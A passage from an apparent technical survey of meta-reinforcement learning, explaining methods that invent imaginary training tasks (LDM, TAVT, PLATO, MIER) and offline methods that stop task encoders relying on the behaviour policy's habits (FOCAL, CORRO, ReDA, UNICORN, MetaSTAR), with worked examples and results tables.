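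3. A mixture worker moves through a real training environment. After each move, a decoder takes the mixed vector and the cell that the worker has reached, and predicts a reward.
4. The mixture worker receives this predicted reward in place of the real one.

The policy learns from all 16 workers, but the encoder and decoder learn only from the real tasks. If $m_t^{(i)}$ is the task vector of normal worker $i$ at time $t$, and there are $n$ normal workers, the mixed vector is

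$$\hat m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,m_t^{(i)},\qquad \alpha_i=\beta w_i-\frac{\beta-1}{n},\qquad (w_1,\dots,w_n)\sim\text{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1).$$

The $w_i$ are random weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, with every such combination equally likely. The final weights $\alpha_i$ also add up to 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ they equal the $w_i$, so the mixture lies between the real vectors. With a larger $\beta$, some $\alpha_i$ can be negative, so the mixture can lie beyond the real vectors.

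Suppose there are two tasks, running at speed 2 and running at speed 1, and the values drawn for them are 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta=2$, the weights become $2\times0.9-0.5=1.3$ and $2\times0.1-0.5=-0.3$. If the task vector changes in proportion to the speed, the imaginary target speed is $1.3\times2-0.3\times1=2.3$, which is faster than either task. With $\beta=1$, the target would be 1.9.

Real mixtures are less tidy than this because LDM draws separate weights for each component of the vector. The normal workers' vectors also keep changing until the workers have identified their own tasks, so an imaginary goal can shift early in a trial.

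### The decoder memorised the training goals

The decoder was also prone to memorisation. A cell outside the 18 training goals never holds a goal during training, so the decoder can predict its reward from the cell alone. When Lee and Chung gave the decoder a test cell, it predicted no goal reward whatever the task vector, so imaginary goals could appear only in the 18 training goal cells.

Their remedy is dropout, which blanks out a random part of a network's input during training. They applied it to the decoder's state input at a rate of 0.7 and left the task vector intact, so the decoder had to rely on the vector. The decoder then predicted high rewards in some cells that had never held a goal. Without dropout, LDM's advantage over RL² on the test goals was insignificant. The advantage grew with the dropout rate, but at 0.9 the decoder became hard to train and performance fell.

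Dropout did not work as a substitute for imaginary tasks. When Lee and Chung applied it to RL²'s state input, training became unstable. They think the reason is that learning a policy from rewards over many steps is harder than predicting a single reward. Dropout also disturbed VariBAD, whose policy shares an encoder with its decoder. LDM avoids this by giving the policy its own encoder.

### When an imaginary task helps and when it misleads

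The full method reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average. In one example from Lee and Chung, the agent searched the training cells first, then the others when it found nothing, and went straight to the goal from the second episode onwards. The wide searcher in the box example does the same, and the arithmetic there shows why a few imaginary tasks can be enough.

Suppose one trial in eight is imaginary, matching LDM's two mixture workers out of 16, and the prize in these trials is equally likely to be in any of boxes 5 to 10. Across all trials, the probability of holding the prize is then about 0.22 for each of boxes 1 to 4 and about 0.02 for each of the others. The best policy still opens boxes 1 to 4 first, so it performs just as well on the real training tasks. If all four are empty, it opens the other six, since even a small prior probability makes them worth searching.

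Imaginary tasks could also make the agent less dependent on the wall colour. A mixture worker would see the colour of a real task while the reward came from a different box, so it would learn to keep searching when the box indicated by the colour was empty. This would work only if the decoder didn't also use the colour to predict the reward.

But training on imaginary tasks can also make an agent perform worse. If the imaginary prizes are only in boxes 8 to 10 and the real one is in box 7, the agent opens seven wrong boxes and scores −7, while the narrow searcher gives up at −4. Mixing tasks can cause such errors when averages of real tasks fall outside the real set, as they do with the half-circle of goals that Rimon and colleagues used.

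### Between the training tasks or beyond them

The value of $\beta$ determines where the imaginary tasks fall. Lee and Chung tested this on a second grid, where some test goals lay between the training goals and others lay further out. With $\beta$ at 1 or 1.5, LDM mainly learned the goals in between. As $\beta$ rose, returns improved on the outer goals and fell on the inner ones. Choosing $\beta$ well therefore requires some idea of where the new tasks will be.

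Lee and Chung also used three standard problems with simulated robots, in which the test tasks lay between the training tasks.

| Problem | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, running in a set direction | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
| Ant, reaching a goal | Distances 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3 | Distance 1.75 |
| Half-cheetah, running at a set speed | Speeds 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 |

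In all three problems, LDM outperformed RL², VariBAD, PEARL and the other methods trained on the same tasks. These problems are a weak test of exploration, though, because the reward at every step helps reveal the target. LDM did nearly as well in its first episode as in its last.

The ant task needed $\beta=2$ even though its test goals were within the training range. The training goals surround the origin, so a mixture of 14 of them usually lands near the origin. If the goals are independent and the weights apply directly to their coordinates, mixing with $\beta=1$ shrinks the typical distance from the origin to about 37% of the original. Mixing with $\beta=2$ shrinks it only to about 56%, which puts more imaginary goals in the gap between the two training regions.

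On the half-cheetah, imaginary tasks delayed overfitting but did not stop it. LDM's test return started above RL²'s, then declined as the real tasks came to dominate training. Lee and Chung settled on four mixture workers out of 16. With only two, the test return soon fell to RL²'s level, and with five, the policy had trouble learning the training tasks.

### Keeping the character of a task

*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that generated experience often fails to preserve the features of the task it should represent. The encoder often mapped this experience to a task vector far from the one used to generate it. LDM also generates only rewards, so it cannot simulate a heavier robot that moves differently.

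Their method, TAVT, arranges the task vectors so that the distance between two of them matches a measure of how much the tasks differ:

$$d(i,j)=\mathbb E_{s,a}\Big[\,|R_i(s,a)-R_j(s,a)|+\eta\,W_2\big(P_i(\cdot|s,a),P_j(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The first term compares the rewards for the same state and action. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ compares the distributions of the next state, and $\eta$ sets its weight. TAVT mixes the vectors with LDM's formula but decodes next states as well as rewards. It also penalises any difference between the mixed vector and the one the encoder recovers from the invented experience. Another network learns to tell invented experience from real, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output.

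Kim and colleagues compared the methods on two robot-arm problems from Meta-World, with test goals either inside or outside the region that the training goals covered. The table gives success rates averaged over five seeds.

| Problem and test goals | RL² | VariBAD | LDM | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, inside | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Reach, outside | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Push, inside | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
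| Push, outside | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

LDM's large advantage over VariBAD did not carry over to these problems. The two methods differ by at most 0.07 in either direction, while the standard deviations are around 0.1. Kim and colleagues ran LDM with its default settings, which may have hurt its performance on the outside goals.

Imagined next states proved riskier than imagined rewards. On walking and hopping robots with varying body mass, TAVT did best when each imagined next state was 10% prediction and 90% the real next state from a training task. Using the full prediction made the agent overestimate its future rewards. With the 10% mix, the agent practised only a weakened version of the change in dynamics.

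### Pushing task vectors outwards

An encoder may give an unfamiliar task a sensible vector, but the policy has still never trained on that vector. Zintgraf and colleagues expected this problem for VariBAD. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address it for agents that learn only from recorded data. Their method, PLATO, assumes that new tasks lie further from the centre of the task vectors than the training tasks do. It moves each training vector $z$ outwards:

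$$z'=z+k\,\sigma\left(\frac{d}{\bar d}\right)^{2}e.$$

Here $d$ is the vector's distance from the centre, and $\bar d$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances. The unit vector $e$ points away from the centre, and $k$ sets the reach. Because of the square, doubling a vector's distance from the centre quadruples its shift, and most of the change happens at the edge.

Ten decoders then predict two to five steps of experience in the imagined task. The method averages their predictions and weights the result by $1/(1+\lambda u)$ when training the policy, where $u$ is the decoders' disagreement and $\lambda$ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the weight. The network that estimates future rewards trains only on real data, so errors in the imagined steps do not enter its targets.

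PLATO had a higher average return on new tasks than five other offline methods in all eight families of simulated robots, but the size of the gain varied. When the ground friction changed, a walking robot trained with PLATO scored 649 on new tasks, close to its 682 on the training tasks and well above the next best method's 454. When a simulated ant had to run in directions roughly opposite to those in training, PLATO scored 139, twice the next best score of 68 but far below its 617 on the training directions.

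It is hard to tell how much the discount for disagreement contributed. Removing it lowered returns in all six task families where Jeong and colleagues tried it. But the average disagreement they measured on new tasks after training was only 0.0009 in one family and 0.0032 in another. With their settings for $\lambda$, both figures give weights above 0.99, which is almost no discount. Disagreement on imagined steps during training may have been larger.

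Jeong and colleagues also derive a bound on the difference between the policy's return on a new task and its return on a nearby training task:

$$|J_{\text{new}}-J_{\text{train}}|\;\lesssim\;L\,k\,\sigma\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{\bar d}\right)^{2}.$$

The bound requires a smooth encoder that gives every task its own vector. The policy's return must change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between task vectors, and the new task's vector must lie close to one of the vectors PLATO produced by pushing outwards. The symbol $\lesssim$ means that small terms for any remaining distance and for curvature are omitted.

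This bound limits how much returns can differ but does not guarantee a good return. A policy that does equally badly on every task satisfies it with $L=0$. A larger reach $k$ covers more new tasks but also allows a larger difference in returns. The derivation does not show that training on the pushed vectors makes $L$ smaller, so the evidence that this training helps comes from the experiments.

The outward assumption can also be wrong. Jeong and colleagues trained an ant on distant goals and held out nearer ones. Pushing the vectors in random directions worked better than pushing them outwards, and PLATO did about as well on the held-out goals as the method it builds on, which does not perturb the vectors. The decoders' disagreement could not be used to detect the problem, because it rose in the outward direction and stayed flat in the inward one. Even when the direction is right, goals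 can be too far away to reach reliably. On a robot-arm problem with goals at about 1.9 times the training radius, no method succeeded more than 10% of the time.

### Mirroring a robot's experience

A designer who knows how the tasks relate to one another can create new ones without a learned decoder. *Toward Task Generalization via Memory Augmentation in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the body symmetry of a four-legged robot and a humanoid to do this. In one experiment, the four-legged robot had to walk to a target, usually with a motor in its left front leg disabled. Mirroring the recorded observations and actions from left to right, or from front to back, turned this into experience with a failure in another leg.

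The method is sound if the mirrored robot moves as an exact mirror image of the original, starts from the same distribution of states and earns the same rewards. A heavy tool on one side of the body would break the first condition. When all three conditions hold, the new experience is as accurate as the original and needs no further simulation.

The new tasks gave their full benefit only when the policy had a memory. A memoryless policy trained on the mirrored data did worse on left front failures than one trained on those failures alone. It took small, cautious steps and often stumbled. A recurrent policy kept its performance on the original failures and also handled the mirrored ones. It turned sideways within the first second and walked dragging the impaired leg.

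Mirroring makes the tasks closer to mutually exclusive, which explains the difference. If only the left front leg ever fails, a memoryless policy can do reasonably well with one way of walking. Once any leg can fail, similar observations require different movements, and a memoryless policy has to compromise because only the recent past shows which leg has failed. Bao and colleagues found the same weakness in a memoryless policy trained directly on failures in all the legs, so the mirrored data did not cause it.

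They also had to augment the memory itself, so they ran the mirrored observations through the recurrent network to compute the hidden states it would have had in the mirrored task. Across eight experiments with joint failures and heavy loads, the recurrent policy performed about as well as one trained on every condition in simulation. It also worked on a real four-legged robot with a failure in either the left front leg or the right hind leg.

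These results show that the agent can learn from mirrored experience, but the experiments do not include failures that mirroring cannot produce, such as two broken motors at once. On the project page, Bao and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to train more efficiently. The evidence supports that claim better than it would support one about unseen tasks.

### Inventing experience after meeting the new task

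All these methods rely on guessing the new tasks in advance. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) instead introduces MIER, a method that adapts after the agent has met the new task. MIER meta-trains a model that predicts rewards and next states from the state, the action and a task vector. At meta-test, the agent collects 200 to 400 steps of real experience, and MIER adjusts the task vector by gradient descent until the model fits this experience. In some problems, it then adjusts the rest of the model.

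The adjusted vector may still be unfamiliar to the policy, so MIER continues to train the policy on relabelled experience. It takes states from the stored experience of all the training tasks, lets the current policy choose new actions, and uses the adjusted model to predict the rewards and next states that the new task would give. Each prediction covers only one step, so errors do not build up over a long imagined episode. (Some offline methods also relabel recorded rewards, but they do so during meta-training.)

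MIER can also check its model before using it. It fits the model to 80% of the new experience, tests it on the rest, and generates training data only if the prediction error is low enough. LDM has no such check, because it trains without data from the target task.

Mendonca and colleagues trained a half-cheetah on target speeds up to 1.5 and tested it on speeds from 2.5 to 3, where MIER outperformed all the earlier methods they compared. It also outperformed them by a large margin when an ant trained on three-quarters of all directions had to run in the remaining quarter. Relabelling improved results both when the rewards were new and when the controls of some joints were reversed. Performance still fell as the test tasks moved further from the training range.

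In later comparisons, LDM did better than MIER on all three of Lee and Chung's robot problems and in all of Kim and colleagues' robot-arm tests, where MIER's success rates were between 0.45 and 0.65.

MIER also depends on what the agent has already found. In Lee and Chung's grid, an agent that has not reached the goal has received −0.1 at every step. A model fitted to those steps can rule out the cells the agent has visited but cannot tell which of the others holds the goal, so relabelling cannot add reliable rewards. LDM trains the agent to search before it meets the task, so it can help with a hidden goal that gives no reward until the agent reaches it.

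## Agents that recognise who collected the data instead of what the task is

Unlike most of the agents so far, an agent in offline meta-RL trains only on recorded data and doesn't act until meta-test. This suits robotics and healthcare, where trial and error can be expensive or dangerous. For each training task, the developer has a dataset of transitions (state, action, reward and next state) collected by a behaviour policy, typically an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on that task alone. But each behaviour policy has distinctive patterns in its actions, and a context encoder can learn to identify the task from them. These patterns are a spurious cue, because at meta-test the agent usually has to collect the context itself.

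### A corridor with two goals

Suppose a corridor has seven cells, numbered from −3 to 3, and every episode starts in cell 0 and lasts three steps. The goal is in cell −3 in the left task and in cell 3 in the right task. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and all other steps earn 0. The data for each task comes from a behaviour policy that always moves straight to the goal. An encoder trained on this data can identify the task from where the reward arrived or from the direction of the first step, and both rules are correct on every recorded episode.

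At meta-test, the agent starts with no information and has to guess. Suppose the goal is on the left and the agent walks right. A sound encoder treats the missing reward in cell 3 as evidence that the goal is on the left, so the agent succeeds in the second episode. A direction-based encoder infers that the goal is on the right, because only that task's behaviour policy walked right in the training data. The agent therefore walks right again, and the new episode strengthens the encoder's wrong inference.

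Averaged over both tasks, the agent with the sound encoder earns 0.5 in the first episode and 1 in every later one. The agent with the direction-based encoder earns 0.5 in every episode, because it never recovers from a wrong first guess. If the experimenter gives both agents a recorded episode from the test task, both earn 1 from the start, so the fault does not show up in this test.

The general problem follows from a factorisation that Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give for recorded contexts. The probability of a context depends on the behaviour policy $\pi_i$ as well as on the task's rewards and dynamics $P_i$. For a context $c$, the evidence for task $i$ over task $j$ is therefore

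$$\log\frac{p(c|i)}{p(c|j)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_i(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_j(a_t|s_t)}+\sum_t\log\frac{P_i(r_t,s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{P_j(r_t,s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}.$$

In the recorded data, both sums help to identify the task. At meta-test, the agent chooses the actions, so the actions alone give no evidence about the task and the encoder should ignore the first sum. But nothing in training on recordings teaches it to do so. In the corridor, the first sum determines which task the encoder infers after one step, before any reward could arrive.

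Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, train an encoder directly on telling the datasets apart. If $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the task vectors for two pieces of recorded experience, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the numbers of the datasets they came from, the loss is

$$\mathbf 1\{y_i=y_j\}\,\|q_i-q_j\|^2+\mathbf 1\{y_i\neq y_j\}\,\frac{\beta}{\|q_i-q_j\|^n+\epsilon}.$$

FOCAL's loss pulls vectors from the same dataset together and pushes vectors from different datasets apart, most strongly when they are close. It doesn't require the encoder to use the rewards. FOCAL's theoretical justification assumes that every state and action leads to a different reward or next state in every task, so that a single transition identifies the task. In the corridor, only the step into an end cell identifies the task. Li and colleagues also assume that recorded data will be available at meta-test, where the encoder can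 rely on the behaviour policy's pattern of actions without harm.

### When the data fit one task as well as two

The corridor data also include no episode that reaches cell 3 without a reward, so even an encoder that uses the rewards has no training example of a missing reward there. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) calls this problem MDP ambiguity. Datasets from two tasks are ambiguous if two different policies acting in a single task could have produced both. The corridor data fit a single task with a reward at each end, and recording more episodes of the same kind would not change that.

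Dorfman and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if, for every pair of tasks, there is some action that both behaviour policies take in the same state and that leads to a different reward or next state in each task. Stepping into cell 3 would meet this condition, but the left task's behaviour policy never does so. The condition usually holds when the tasks' rewards differ in almost every state, as they do when a robot has to run at a different target speed in each task. It often fails when the agent is rewarded only at the goal.

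Their remedy for tasks that differ only in their rewards is reward relabelling:

1. Take a recorded trial from one task, consisting of several episodes.
2. Choose another task at random and take episodes that its behaviour policy recorded.
3. Keep the states and actions of those episodes, but recalculate every reward with the first task's reward function.
4. Put the relabelled episodes in place of the first or second half of the trial.
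5. Train a VariBAD encoder on the mixed trials.
6. Run the encoder over each trial, attach its belief at every step to the recorded state, and train the policy on the result with a standard algorithm that can learn from old data.

In the corridor, the left task's data would then include trials in which the agent walks right, receives no reward, then walks left and reaches the goal. A searching agent does this after a wrong guess, although no behaviour policy acted this way.

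Dorfman and colleagues tested this on a point that had to find a goal on a half-circle and was rewarded only near it. Without relabelling, the agent came to believe that the goal was in the first part of the half-circle it visited, an error much like that of the direction-based encoder in the corridor. With relabelling, the agent searched along the half-circle in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. It also did better than PEARL, even though PEARL could act in the training tasks. Relabelling had little effect on problems where the tasks differed almost everywhere, as the condition predicts.

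The recordings still had to cover enough of the environment. A simulated ant searching for a goal on the half-circle earned an average return of 171.8 when the recorded episodes started from many places, but 99.2 when they all started from one. Adding conservative Q-learning, a method designed for recorded data, raised the lower figure only to 112.4.

Relabelling requires the reward function of every training task. Dorfman and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because the developer normally defines the goal, but logs may list the rewards received without giving any way to calculate the rewards under other tasks. Relabelling also doesn't work for tasks with different dynamics, because a changed next state would alter the rest of the episode. For those tasks, Dorfman and colleagues recommend policy replaying, in which the developer also runs each behaviour policy in the other tasks.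 This greatly improved results when a point had to find the only exit from a circular room, but the developer has to do it during data collection.

### A context collected by another task's policy

Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, devised a more direct test of whether an encoder depends on the behaviour policy. They trained a separate agent on each task and saved copies at different stages of training. In the standard test, the encoder receives an episode recorded by the agent trained on the test task. In the swapped test, it receives an episode in which a saved agent from an arbitrary task acts in the test task. The rewards and dynamics still come from the test task, but the behaviour was learned on another one.

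The table gives average returns when a half-cheetah had to run at a target speed. Returns closer to zero are better. Offline PEARL is PEARL's encoder trained on recorded data, and CORRO is Yuan and Lu's method. The last row is for an encoder that received the true target speeds during training.

| Encoder | Context from the task's own agent | Context from another task's agent | Context from random actions |
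|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | −31.2 | −242.7 | −35.4 |
| FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 | −41.6 |
| CORRO | −33.7 | −89.7 | −42.9 |
| Trained on true speeds | −31.6 | −32.1 | −37.6 |

The encoder trained on true speeds (last row) lost almost nothing in the swapped test, so the other agent's episodes contained enough information about the task. The other encoders' performance dropped because they failed to use that information.

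Collecting data with random actions did little harm, so a change of collector is not enough on its own to cause the failure. The recordings cover each agent's whole training, including an early phase of nearly random behaviour, so random actions probably appeared in the recordings for every task. Data from an agent trained for another speed is more misleading because it resembles the recordings for that speed.

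The half-cheetah is also the most extreme case. In a navigation problem where an optimal policy scores about −5 and a random one about −9, the swap lowered Offline PEARL's score by 1.34, FOCAL's by 1.28 and CORRO's by 1.20. CORRO scored highest but was almost as sensitive to the swap. When an ant had to run in a set direction, FOCAL's return fell from 109.8 to 53.5, while Offline PEARL's fell only from 155.4 to 141.5 and CORRO's hardly changed. On walking and hopping robots with varying physical parameters, most changes were small compared with the variation between runs.

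### How CORRO makes the encoder use rewards

CORRO first encodes every transition separately and then combines the results, giving more weight to some transitions than to others. It trains the transition encoder by contrast. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the vectors for two transitions from the same task. CORRO also invents alternative versions of the first transition, with the same state and action but with a reward and next state that another task might have given. If $z^*$ runs over $z'$ and the vectors of these alternatives, the encoder maximises

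$$\log\frac{\exp S(z,z')}{\sum_{z^*}\exp S(z,z^*)},$$

where $S$ measures how similar two vectors are. The encoder can distinguish the original from its alternatives only by the reward and the next state, since everything else is the same.

Yuan and Lu assume that the reward functions are unknown, so CORRO has to generate the alternatives in one of two ways. It can train a generative model on the data from all tasks and sample rewards and next states from it, or add random noise to the recorded reward. The noise method works only for tasks that differ in their rewards.

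On the half-cheetah's swapped test, matched alternatives made with the generative model gave a return of −89.7, and those made with noise gave −84.5. Using transitions from other tasks as the alternatives, without matching the states and actions, gave −97.6. FOCAL with a contrastive loss, still applied to whole stretches of experience, gave −208.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from encoding single transitions, and matching the alternatives added a little more. A single step reveals much less about how the collector behaves than a stretch of 200 steps does.

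Yuan and Lu also tried relabelling with reward and dynamics models trained separately on each task's dataset. This scored −245.3 on the swapped test, worse than no relabelling. Each model had to predict outcomes for states that only other tasks' policies had visited, where its predictions were least reliable.

### Removing the behaviour policy's trace

Later methods try to remove information about the behaviour policy from the task vector. CSRO uses an information bottleneck, which Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues describe as a penalty on an upper bound for the mutual information between the task vector and the recorded states and actions. A second network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the task vector from a state and action alone. The encoder's penalty increases with how much better these predictions fit the true pairs than mismatched ones.

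Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues' own method, ER-TRL, avoids the Gaussian assumption about the task vector. It trains a generator to imitate the recorded actions, given the state and the task vector, while a discriminator learns to tell the imitations from real actions. If the task vector reveals what the behaviour policy does, the generator can produce a narrow range of actions. If it reveals nothing, the generator has to cover the actions of all the behaviour policies. ER-TRL therefore trains the encoder to make the generated actions as varied as possible, and measures their variety by

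$$\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma,$$

where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. FOCAL's loss remains in place to keep the tasks apart.

In *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024) change the data instead. They illustrate the problem with a pendulum under normal and doubled gravity. The training data come from a fairly good policy under normal gravity and a weaker one under doubled gravity. At meta-test, the encoder receives a context collected by a weaker policy under normal gravity. Encoders trained without the augmentation mapped this context to a task vector too close to the one for doubled gravity, because they had linked the policy's skill to the task.

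ReDA first learns a model of each task's dynamics. An adversarial policy then acts inside these models and earns reward for producing experience that the encoder assigns to the wrong task. Training alternates between this policy and the encoder, which learns from the experience the policy produces. A penalty keeps the policy away from regions where the models are uncertain, and a bonus for ordinary task reward keeps its behaviour relevant.

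Jia and colleagues trained on data from only one, three or five saved policies per task, so their data covered much less behaviour than Yuan and Lu's. Across 21 settings with different robots and physical parameters, ReDA averaged 3,073 when the agent collected its own context and 2,845 when the context came from policies left out of training. CORRO's average fell from 2,315 to 1,822, which was lower than that of a simpler agent with no special training for its encoder. These averages combine raw scores, so robots with high returns count for more. More policies did not always help, as ReDA's score on the half-cheetah with varying gravity fell from 6,772 with one policy to 4,549 with five, perhaps because the extra policies were weaker.

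Another approach trains the encoder to predict what the task does. UNICORN adds a decoder that predicts the reward and next state from the task vector, state and action. Its theory splits each context into the behaviour part $X_b=(s,a)$ and the task part $X_t=(r,s')$, and bounds how much the task vector $Z$ reveals about the task $M$:

$$I(Z;X_t|X_b)\;\le\;I(Z;M)\;\le\;I(Z;X_t|X_b)+I(Z;X_b).$$

The term $I(Z;X_t|X_b)$ measures how much information the vector carries about rewards and next states once the states and actions are known. The aim is to increase this term while limiting $I(Z;X_b)$, the information the vector carries about the behaviour policy through those states and actions.

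*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pursues this aim with a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. Its method, MetaSTAR, compresses each state and the preceding reward into a short code. A transformer, a network that can relate any step of a sequence to any earlier one, then predicts the next code from the past codes and actions. The same transformer produces the task vector, and FOCAL's loss again keeps the vectors of different tasks apart. The world model also generates experience for training the policy, and MetaSTAR deliberately keeps value estimates low for actions that the recordings don't support.

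Qian and colleagues prove that if the average divergence between predicted and actual codes is at most $\varepsilon$, two behaviour policies in the same task produce distributions of task vectors that differ by less than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where 1 is the largest possible difference. The goal is well chosen, because it allows the vector to depend on the task but not on who acted in it, but the guarantee is weak. It assumes that a small prediction error also makes the task vectors consistent for every behaviour policy, including those with no recordings. Training also stops reducing the divergence once it reaches 1, where the bound is $\sqrt2$ and therefore larger than any possible difference.

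### Recorded and self-collected context compared

The most informative comparison tests the same agent first with a recorded context and then with one it collects itself. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both did this with an ant that had to run in a set direction. The table gives average returns, with the recorded context first. Because Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues scaled their returns so that a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100, only the relative drops are comparable between columns.

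| Method | Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 60.8, then 42.4 | 194, then 115 |
| CORRO | not tested | 183, then 149 |
| CSRO | 65.2, then 54.6 | 141, then 109 |
| UNICORN | 62.3, then 41.3 | 210, then 140 |
| ER-TRL | 69.1, then 53.6 | not tested |
| MetaSTAR | not tested | 236, then 230 |

FOCAL and UNICORN lost between 30% and 41% of their return, and CSRO lost between 16% and 23%. CSRO's penalty therefore seems to make the encoder less dependent on the behaviour policy, although CSRO's overall returns were low in Qian and colleagues' experiment. ER-TRL's return fell by 22% in the same experiment, more than CSRO's. On most of the other problems, ER-TRL's advantage was a higher return with either kind of context.

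MetaSTAR's score fell by only 3% on the ant, but it fell further on some other problems. On the half-cheetah with target speeds, it fell from −33 to −60, while FOCAL's fell from −36 to −57. On a navigation problem with a reward only near the goal, MetaSTAR's score fell from 42 to 21, which was still the best with self-collected context; CORRO scored 10. Qian and colleagues used three random seeds. Some of MetaSTAR's advantage may come from its imagined experience.

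FOCAL's performance on the half-cheetah dropped only modestly, to −57, when it used its own exploration in the later study. It fell to −204 in Yuan and Lu's swapped test, where another task's agent collected the data. The swapped test shows that an encoder depends on the behaviour policy, but it can greatly exaggerate how much performance drops in actual use.

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues expected their penalty to help most in problems whose tasks require very different behaviour. They measured how much the expert policies differed in each problem and compared this with the improvement from the penalty. The correlation was 0.75 on tasks from the training range and 0.69 on tasks outside it. With so few problems, neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

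*Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for these penalties on eight kinds of robot-arm task from Meta-World. Averaged over the eight, FOCAL succeeded in 80% of attempts, UNICORN in 76%, and CSRO and ER-TRL in 74% each. On pushing an object to a goal, FOCAL succeeded 46% of the time, CSRO 21% and ER-TRL 17%. The paper's own method, FLORA, averaged 86% over the eight kinds of task. It uses a more flexible distribution for its task vectors and corrects value estimates for actions outside the data, so it addresses a partly different problem.

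Wang and colleagues suggest that CSRO's penalty makes the task vectors too sparse and too independent, which would hide what the tasks have in common. Their test also gave every encoder a recorded context from the test task. The behaviour policy's habits were still a useful cue there, just as the wall colour was in the box example's training tasks, so removing them could hurt performance without the usual benefit. Results varied widely between runs, particularly on the harder tasks. They do not show how the methods would compare for an agent that has to explore for itself.

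### Stored and fresh experience in PEARL

PEARL has a similar mismatch even though it collects all its own training data. Its encoder trains on transitions drawn at random from many stored episodes, which cover more of the environment than the few complete episodes it receives at meta-test. *Learning Context-aware Task Reasoning for Efficient Meta-reinforcement Learning* proposes CASTER to reduce this "meta-overfitting". The paper's test compared returns when the encoder received stored transitions with returns when it received an equal number from two new episodes. CASTER reduced meta-overfitting by up to 75%, the best result from three problems chosen because they showed the mismatch most clearly.

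CASTER trains one policy to explore and another to perform the task. The exploration policy is rewarded for behaving unpredictably, which makes its episodes more like random samples of the stored data. It is also rewarded for finding transitions that the current estimate of the task predicts poorly, since these are likely to change the estimate. An attention-based encoder then relates the transitions to one another, so that a low reward in one can help to interpret a high reward in another.

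When an ant had to reach a goal, CASTER's exploration produced rewards between −25 and 0, while PEARL's stayed between −7 and −3. But variety was not enough by itself. On a simpler navigation problem, all the exploration strategies eventually did equally well with stored data, but an agent that explored at random did much worse with fresh data. This suggests that the fresh episodes lacked useful information. That is a separate problem from relying on the behaviour policy's habits, so penalising that reliance would not fix it.

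### When behaviour and task cannot be separated

Penalties on the task vector have a more basic problem. In the corridor, an encoder that uses the rewards and one that uses the direction walked can produce the same vector for every recorded episode. Any loss computed only from these vectors and the recorded data is then the same for both, so it cannot favour the encoder that uses the rewards. CSRO's penalty would count against both, because a vector that correctly identifies the left task also reveals that the behaviour policy walked left. ER-TRL has the same conflict between a loss that separates the tasks and a term that hides the actions.

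The table applies UNICORN's decomposition to whole corridor episodes from three kinds of behaviour policy, with the two tasks equally likely, to show how much depends on the data. The last column is the share of recorded episodes on which a direction-based encoder would identify the task correctly.

| Behaviour policy | Information about the task in the direction | Extra information in the reward | Accuracy from direction alone |
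|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks to its own goal | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |
| Walks to the wrong end in one episode out of ten | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 90% |
| Walks to each end equally often | 0 bits | 1 bit | 50% |

When the policy always walks to its own goal, the reward adds no information once the direction is known. UNICORN's lower bound is then zero, and training to predict rewards does not push the encoder to use them to identify the task. With one wrong turn in ten, the data satisfy Dorfman and colleagues' condition, and a sound encoder can learn what a missing reward means. But an encoder that ignores the rewards still identifies the task correctly in 90% of the recordings, so training only weakly favours using them. Policy replaying produces the third case, in which only the reward identifies the task.

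Yuan and Lu's navigation experiment shows the same limit in practice. The behaviour policies moved in different directions, so few state-action pairs appeared in more than one task. CORRO's generative model learned a single outcome for each pair, and the alternatives it generated hardly differed from the originals. The agent scored −9.4 in both the standard and the swapped test, worse than a random policy's score of about −9. Adding noise to the rewards raised these scores to −5.2 and −6.4.

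Noise makes the encoder sensitive to rewards, but it doesn't provide all the missing information. In the corridor, the encoder could learn from noise that a missing reward in cell 3 differs from the recorded one, but not that the goal must then be in cell −3, because that follows only if there is exactly one goal. ReDA has a similar limit, since its models must predict outcomes in places that a task's behaviour policy never visited.

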